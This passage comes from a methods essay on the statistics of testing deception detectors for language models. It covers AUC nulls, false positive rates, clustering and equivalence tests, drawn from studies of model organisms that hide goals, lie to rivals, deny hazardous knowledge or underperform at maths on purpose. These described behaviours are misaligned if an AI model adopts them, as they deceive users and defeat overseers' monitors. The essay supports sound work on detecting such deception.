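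These false positive rates are per turn, while the detection rates are per run. Runs in the study averaged 16 turns. If false alarms on different turns were independent, an FPR of 1% per turn would mean false alarms in 15% of honest runs. The AUC shows that the true figure for these runs must be much lower. At the 1% threshold, 30 of the 37 deceptive runs score below the cutoff, so every honest run above the cutoff outscores at least 30 deceptive ones. If k honest runs are above it, the AUC is at most

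1 − (30/37) × (k/295)

An AUC of 0.979 allows at most 7 of the 295 honest runs (2.4%) to trigger an alarm. At the 5% threshold, the probe catches every deceptive run, and the AUC sets no upper limit on false alarms because honest runs that score between the threshold and the lowest-scoring deceptive run don't lower the AUC. An operator would need the false positive rate per run.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) report intervals and sample sizes for a harder problem in *Telling FIBS*. They studied eight model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw. Each organism pursues a hidden goal and denies it when asked. Detectors had to distinguish these lies from honest denials of goals the organism doesn't have. One detector was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Another was an "axial"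 probe, a small neural network that combines activations from several layers and many tokens.

| Hidden goal | Detector | Lies / honest denials | AUC [95% interval] | Lies flagged at 2% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend a fictional GPU company | oracle | 255 / 434 | 1.00 [0.99, 1.00] | 99% |
| Praise Anthropic researchers' work | oracle | 306 / 287 | 0.85 [0.78, 0.91] | 13% |
| Praise Anthropic researchers' work | axial probe | 306 / 287 | 0.91 [0.87, 0.95] | 42% |
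| Present itself favourably | axial probe | 261 / 209 | 0.90 [0.85, 0.95] | 17% |
| Assume that the user is a woman | axial probe | 621 / 475 | 0.81 [0.73, 0.87] | 48% |
| Underperform at maths in English | oracle | 282 / 277 | 0.80 [0.74, 0.85] | 6% |
| Underperform at maths in English | axial probe | 282 / 277 | 0.63 [0.54, 0.71] | 5% |

The oracle's AUC ranged from 0.80 to 1.00 across the eight organisms, and every interval is far above 0.5, so both nulls are clearly false. But these AUCs are a poor guide to detection at a low FPR. The axial probe had a higher AUC for the self-promoting organism (0.90) than for the one that assumes the user is a woman (0.81), yet it flagged 17% of the first organism's lies and 48% of the second's.

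For the organism that underperforms at maths, the oracle flagged 18 of 282 lies (6%). If lies and honest denials had normal scores with equal spreads, an AUC of 0.80 would imply a detection rate of 19% at an FPR of 2%. We can't treat the 18 lies as independent, because each question had up to eight responses and all 18 could come from three questions. Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold on the same honest denials they used to measure the FPR. A claim about future alarms would need a threshold fixed on separate data, as in Gao's study.

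Rejecting either null also doesn't show that a probe detects lies. The organism that recommends the GPU company does so only when its instructions mark the user as an enterprise customer. For free-tier users, it recommended the company in 0 of 159 test questions, so its denial of the goal is arguably true. The axial probe still had an AUC of 0.745 for separating these denials from honest denials of other goals, although it flagged only 2% of the free-tier denials at the threshold for enterprise users. The two sets of denials answer questions on different subjects, which could separate their scores and lead to rejecting either null even if all the answers are honest.

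### AUCs near 0.5

The choice of null could matter more for the weakest results in Bajwa and Poesio's study. They trained a logistic-regression probe to detect deception from the last token of a model's answer. The AUC was 0.996 on held-out data of the same kind as the training data, but fell to 0.571 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.61) on two new datasets combined, where the probe caught 2.3% of deceptive answers at an FPR of 1%. The combined data had 398 honest and 398 deceptive answers, and 371 of each came from role-playing scenarios. On the role-playing answers alone, the AUC was 0.554 (interval 0.51 to 0.60).

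With 398 answers in each group, the classical standard error is 0.0205, so the AUC of 0.571 is 3.5 standard errors above 0.5. Unequal spreads can raise the variance by at most half when the groups are the same size. Even then, the AUC would be 2.8 standard errors above 0.5 (two-sided p = 0.005). For the role-playing answers, the p-value is 0.011 with the classical standard error and 0.038 with the largest possible one. The honest and deceptive answers also share scenarios, which probably makes the AUC more precise than these calculations assume.

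The choice of null therefore can't change whether the result is significant at the 5% level in either case. With 371 answers in each group, it could matter only for an AUC between about 0.542 and 0.551 (or the same distance below 0.5). AUCs closer to 0.5 aren't significant under either null, and those farther away are significant under both.

These results are good evidence that the probe tends to rank deceptive answers higher, but weak evidence that it beats random flagging at a high threshold. At an FPR of 1%, the probe catches 2.3% of deceptive answers, or about nine, and flags three or four honest ones. Random flagging would produce a split at least this favourable roughly 7% to 13% of the time.

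*Confidently Deceptive* (2026) has a result closer to the borderline. One of its deception scores depends on how little a model believes its own answer. For one model, with 27 responses labelled deceptive, the AUC was 0.600 and the bootstrap interval ran from 0.500 to 0.696. A two-sided bootstrap test of AUC = 0.5 would therefore have a p-value of about 0.05. With 27 deceptive responses, the classical standard error is at least 0.056 however many other responses there are, so the Mann-Whitney p-value would be at least 0.07. The two tests might give different verdicts at a strict 5% cutoff, but neither result would justify much confidence in the score.

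Clustering matters more in one of Hollinsworth and colleagues' weaker results, the axial probe's AUC of 0.63 for the organism that underperforms at maths. Their interval, which comes from resampling whole questions, extends about 0.08 either side. The classical standard error, which treats the 559 responses as independent, would give a margin of only 0.05. The wider interval corresponds to almost three times the variance, twice what unequal spreads alone could explain with groups of nearly equal size. An AUC of 0.55 on these responses would look significant if we ignored the clustering by question, but not with the wider interval.

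### AUCs below 0.5

Some probes rank cases in the wrong order on new data. Jayabahu produced this effect with a simple game in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026). A language model learns a secret bit (0 or 1) and must report it truthfully to an ally but give a rival the opposite. The model, Gemma-2-9B, had learned to lie to rivals every time. Jayabahu trained a linear probe to read the bit from the model's activations, using only conversations with allies. On about 150 test conversations with rivals, the probe's AUC averaged 0.006 over three training runs.

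Reversing the score would turn an AUC of 0.006 into 0.994, so the score still carries almost perfect information about the bit. The low AUC therefore doesn't show that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it. A second probe, trained on conversations with both allies and rivals, had an AUC of 1.000 on the same activations. It used about twice as many examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from including rivals. The secret bit was also stated in the prompt, so the probe may just be reading a retained copy of it.

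Jayabahu's explanation is that the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same in conversations with allies, so the training data can't show which one the probe has learned to detect. If it has learned the answer, it will be right for allies and reversed for rivals. Flipping the probe's sign would then correct its results for rivals but reverse them for allies.

This example also shows that pooling can hide information from both tests. Suppose a score is high when the model should answer 1 and low when it should answer 0. If the test data have equal numbers of ally and rival conversations, half of the scores are high and half are low for either value of the secret bit. If the high and low scores are also distributed alike for allies and rivals, both F = G and AUC = 0.5 hold in the pooled data. Yet anyone who knew which conversations involved rivals could determine the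 bit perfectly from the score.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) found the same reversal in *Beyond Liars' Bench*. They trained five types of probe on general examples of lying and tested them on models that falsely denied knowing how to carry out a hazardous task. With activations from Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, the AUCs were between 0.12 and 0.19 at both layers they tried. They call this "anti-transfer" and infer that the model represents these denials in the opposite way to ordinary fabrications. Elsewhere they describe two of the probes, with AUCs of 0.13 to 0.15, as near chance on the same data. This is wrong, because an AUC of 0.13 is as far from 0.5 as an AUC of 0.87.

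The result also doesn't fully support the inference about opposite representations. The probes may have learned something that usually accompanies lying in the training data but is more common in honest answers here. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found a related failure with probes for five types of truth. Each probe worked on the other types but did poorly when the model lied to agree with a user or when the user expected a false answer. A probe trained on all these kinds of data worked well on each of them.

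A reversed ranking may come from the probe rather than the language model. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 variants of an instruction to deceive rivals. On conversations with rivals under one variant, a probe trained for that variant had an AUC of 0.080, while a probe trained on a reference instruction had an AUC of 0.986. Both probes had classified every held-out conversation with allies correctly.

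An average AUC below 0.5 is weaker evidence of reversal than a single AUC far below 0.5. Jayabahu cites a mean AUC of 0.376, with a standard deviation of 0.261, across four models that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning. If the standard deviation is across the four models, the standard error of the mean is 0.13, so the mean is less than one standard error below 0.5.

A one-sided test for whether a monitor works would give a p-value near 1 for Jayabahu's rival conversations. That is correct for a monitor with a fixed scale, but a reader who saw only the p-value could think the score was merely uninformative. The AUC and its two-sided interval show the reversal if the score keeps its original direction, as it does in the audit of 11,019 model outputs in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026). With 75 cases in each group, choosing the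 better direction after seeing the data would give a useless score an average AUC of 0.54.

### Why *Beyond Liars' Bench* relies on the AUC

Moustafa and colleagues study how well a model's activations separate truthful from deceptive answers. They use the AUC as their primary measure because it doesn't depend on a threshold. They acknowledge that a deployed lie detector would have to meet a strict FPR limit, but they leave performance at such limits to future work.

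Their results show why a default threshold would be a bad substitute. In one test, models chose wrong answers to multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects. At the earlier of the two layers, the logistic-regression probe had an AUC of 0.64 and a simpler probe based on group averages had an AUC of 0.62. At the default threshold, the logistic-regression probe caught 96% of the lies and the simpler probe caught none. The two probes ranked the answers about equally well, so the difference in detection reflects where the threshold fell.

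The AUC of a transferred probe measures how well one direction, learned from other data, ranks the new cases, not how well the activations separate lies from truth. For false denials of hazardous knowledge, the transferred probes had AUCs below 0.2, while fresh probes trained on half of the new data had AUCs of 0.94 and 0.95 on the other half. The comparison isn't exact, because the fresh probes read activations from a follow-up question instead of the answer itself. It still shows that a low transfer AUC doesn't mean the information is missing.

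Averaging these AUCs makes the problem worse. The logistic-regression probe's average AUC over four datasets and two layers was 0.47, which looks like chance. But the individual values ranged from 0.13 to 0.84, and several were far from 0.5 in opposite directions.

The study therefore combines two questions that need different nulls. The first is whether activations contain information about lying. The equality null is the right one to test here, applied to the activations themselves or to a probe trained on separate data from the same source. The second is whether a direction learned from one kind of lie also ranks another kind correctly. The AUC null fits this question, and the AUC is a good measure for it if the researcher reports each dataset separately.

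Moustafa and colleagues also compare types of probe. On one dataset, for example, one probe had an AUC of 0.61 and logistic regression had 0.56. They deliberately avoid strong claims and rely on the direction of such differences instead of exhaustive significance testing. But even a modest claim that one probe is better should be tested against the null that the two AUCs are equal, and it needs an interval for the difference. Hollinsworth and colleagues scored the same responses with two detectors and calculated such intervals. For the organism that underperforms at maths, the oracle's AUC was 0.17 higher than the axial probe's, with an interval from 0.11 to 0.25.

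### When a test does not reject

A researcher may want to show that a probe performs no better than chance, for example to argue that training has removed some information from a model. A non-significant test result is not enough to show this. With 100 harmful and 1,000 benign cases and equal score distributions, the standard error of the AUC is 0.030, so the 95% interval extends about 0.06 either side of the estimate. An observed AUC of 0.55 would have an interval from 0.49 to 0.61, so it would not differ significantly from 0.5, but the true AUC could still be 0.60. If the true AUC were 0.55, a two-sided test at the 5% level would detect the difference only about 38% of the time.

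An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Before seeing the results, the researcher chooses a margin δ, the largest distance from 0.5 that is too small to matter. There are two null hypotheses:

AUC ≤ 0.5 − δ

AUC ≥ 0.5 + δ

The researcher tests each null at the 5% level and claims equivalence only after rejecting both. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the AUC lies entirely between 0.5 − δ and 0.5 + δ. The standard error must be valid when the distributions differ, since they need not be equal under either null. Label shuffling can't test these nulls because it relies on F = G.

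With 100 harmful and 1,000 benign cases, the 90% interval extends 0.0498 on either side of the sample AUC. An equivalence margin of 0.05 is therefore almost useless, because the sample AUC would have to be within 0.0002 of 0.5. With a margin of 0.10, it would have to be between 0.45 and 0.55, which happens about 90% of the time if the distributions are equal. For an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within 0.05, the researcher would need about 315 harmful cases and 3,150 benign ones, or about 570 of each.

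A probe can be significantly better than chance and still pass an equivalence test. For Bajwa and Poesio's role-playing answers, the 90% interval for the AUC is roughly 0.52 to 0.59. The probe ranks deceptive answers higher than chance would, but a researcher who had chosen a margin of 0.10 in advance would count the improvement as too small to matter.

The same method works for a difference between two AUCs. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, trained two models to agree less often with users' mistakes and tested whether this changed how well a probe trained on such agreement detected false statements. Pandey set a margin of 0.05 in advance, which is good practice. After training, the AUC fell from 0.844 to 0.836 in one model and from 0.674 to 0.648 in the other. Pandey concluded that the probe's performance was equivalent because both changes were within the margin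 and the intervals for the separate AUCs overlapped.

Neither fact is enough to show equivalence, because the confidence interval for the change has to be within the margin, and small samples make overlapping intervals more likely. The test had 100 true and 100 false statements, so a standard approximation gives the AUC of 0.674 a standard error of about 0.038. The estimates before and after training come from the same statements, so their errors partly cancel. But the fall of 0.026 would pass the equivalence test only if the two estimates had a correlation above about 0.93. For the other model's fall of 0.008, a correlation of 0.59 would be enough. The conclusion is therefore plausible for the second model but uncertain for the first.

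Hollinsworth and colleagues report the intervals needed to test equivalence in a comparison of training datasets. For one probe and model, increasing the training data from 39,000 to 153,000 examples changed the AUC by 0.0005, with a 95% interval from −0.003 to 0.004. This would establish equivalence within 0.005 if they had chosen that margin beforehand. In another comparison, they describe the oracle and the axial probe as "level" on four organisms where the interval for the difference included zero. Without a margin, this means only that they found no clear difference.

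A score with an AUC equivalent to 0.5 may still be useful for raising alarms, because the cumulative score distributions for harmful and benign cases may cross. A researcher who claims that a monitor detects almost nothing at a given threshold should report an upper confidence limit on its detection rate at that threshold. If the monitor catches none of 100 independent harmful cases, the one-sided 95% upper limit is about 3%.

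### Matching claims to nulls

The table gives the null and the interval needed for each kind of claim. The cases used to compute every interval or p-value should be independent units, such as whole conversations or questions.

| Claim | Null hypothesis to reject | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| The score carries information about harm | F = G | A permutation p-value on held-out cases, from a statistic chosen in advance |
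| Harmful cases tend to outscore benign ones | AUC ≤ 0.5 | A confidence interval for the AUC that doesn't assume F = G |
| The ranking is reversed on new data | AUC ≥ 0.5 | The same interval, with the score's original direction |
| The ranking is good enough for a stated purpose | AUC ≤ a minimum above 0.5 | A lower confidence limit for the AUC |
| One probe ranks cases better than another | Its AUC is no higher than the other's | An interval for the difference on the same cases |
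| The AUC is practically 0.5 | AUC at least δ away from 0.5 | A 90% interval inside the margin |
| A change left the AUC practically the same | The AUC changed by at least δ | A 90% interval for the change, inside the margin |
| The monitor works within a false alarm budget | TPR below its target, or FPR above its cap | A lower limit for the TPR and an upper limit for the FPR, at a threshold fixed in advance |
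| The monitor misses nearly all harm at its threshold | TPR ≥ a stated small value | An upper confidence limit for the TPR |
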